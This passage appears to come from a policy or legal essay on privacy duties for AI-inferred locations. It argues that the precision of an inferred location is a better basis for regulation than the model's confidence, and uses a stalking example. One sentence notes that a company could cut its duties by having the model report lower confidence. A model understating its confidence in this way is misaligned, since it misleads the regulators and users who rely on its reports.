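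Duties could also increase with the precision of a location and the model's confidence in it, which would be one way to make protection scalable, as Purtova wanted. "Probably Austria" would need hardly any protection, while a street address that the model was nearly sure of would need a great deal. California's 1,850-foot radius is a crude version of this, with a single precision threshold and no test of confidence.

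Precision is a better measure than confidence for deciding whether to treat an inferred location like a recorded one. If a model names three possible buildings with little confidence in any of them, a stalker can check all three in an afternoon. The low confidence hardly protects the person being stalked, and it exposes the residents of the other two buildings as well. A company could also reduce its duties under a confidence test by having the model report lower confidence. Confidence is more useful for deciding what a company must tell its users. Someone who receives a single address should at least be told, before going there, that the model is often wrong.
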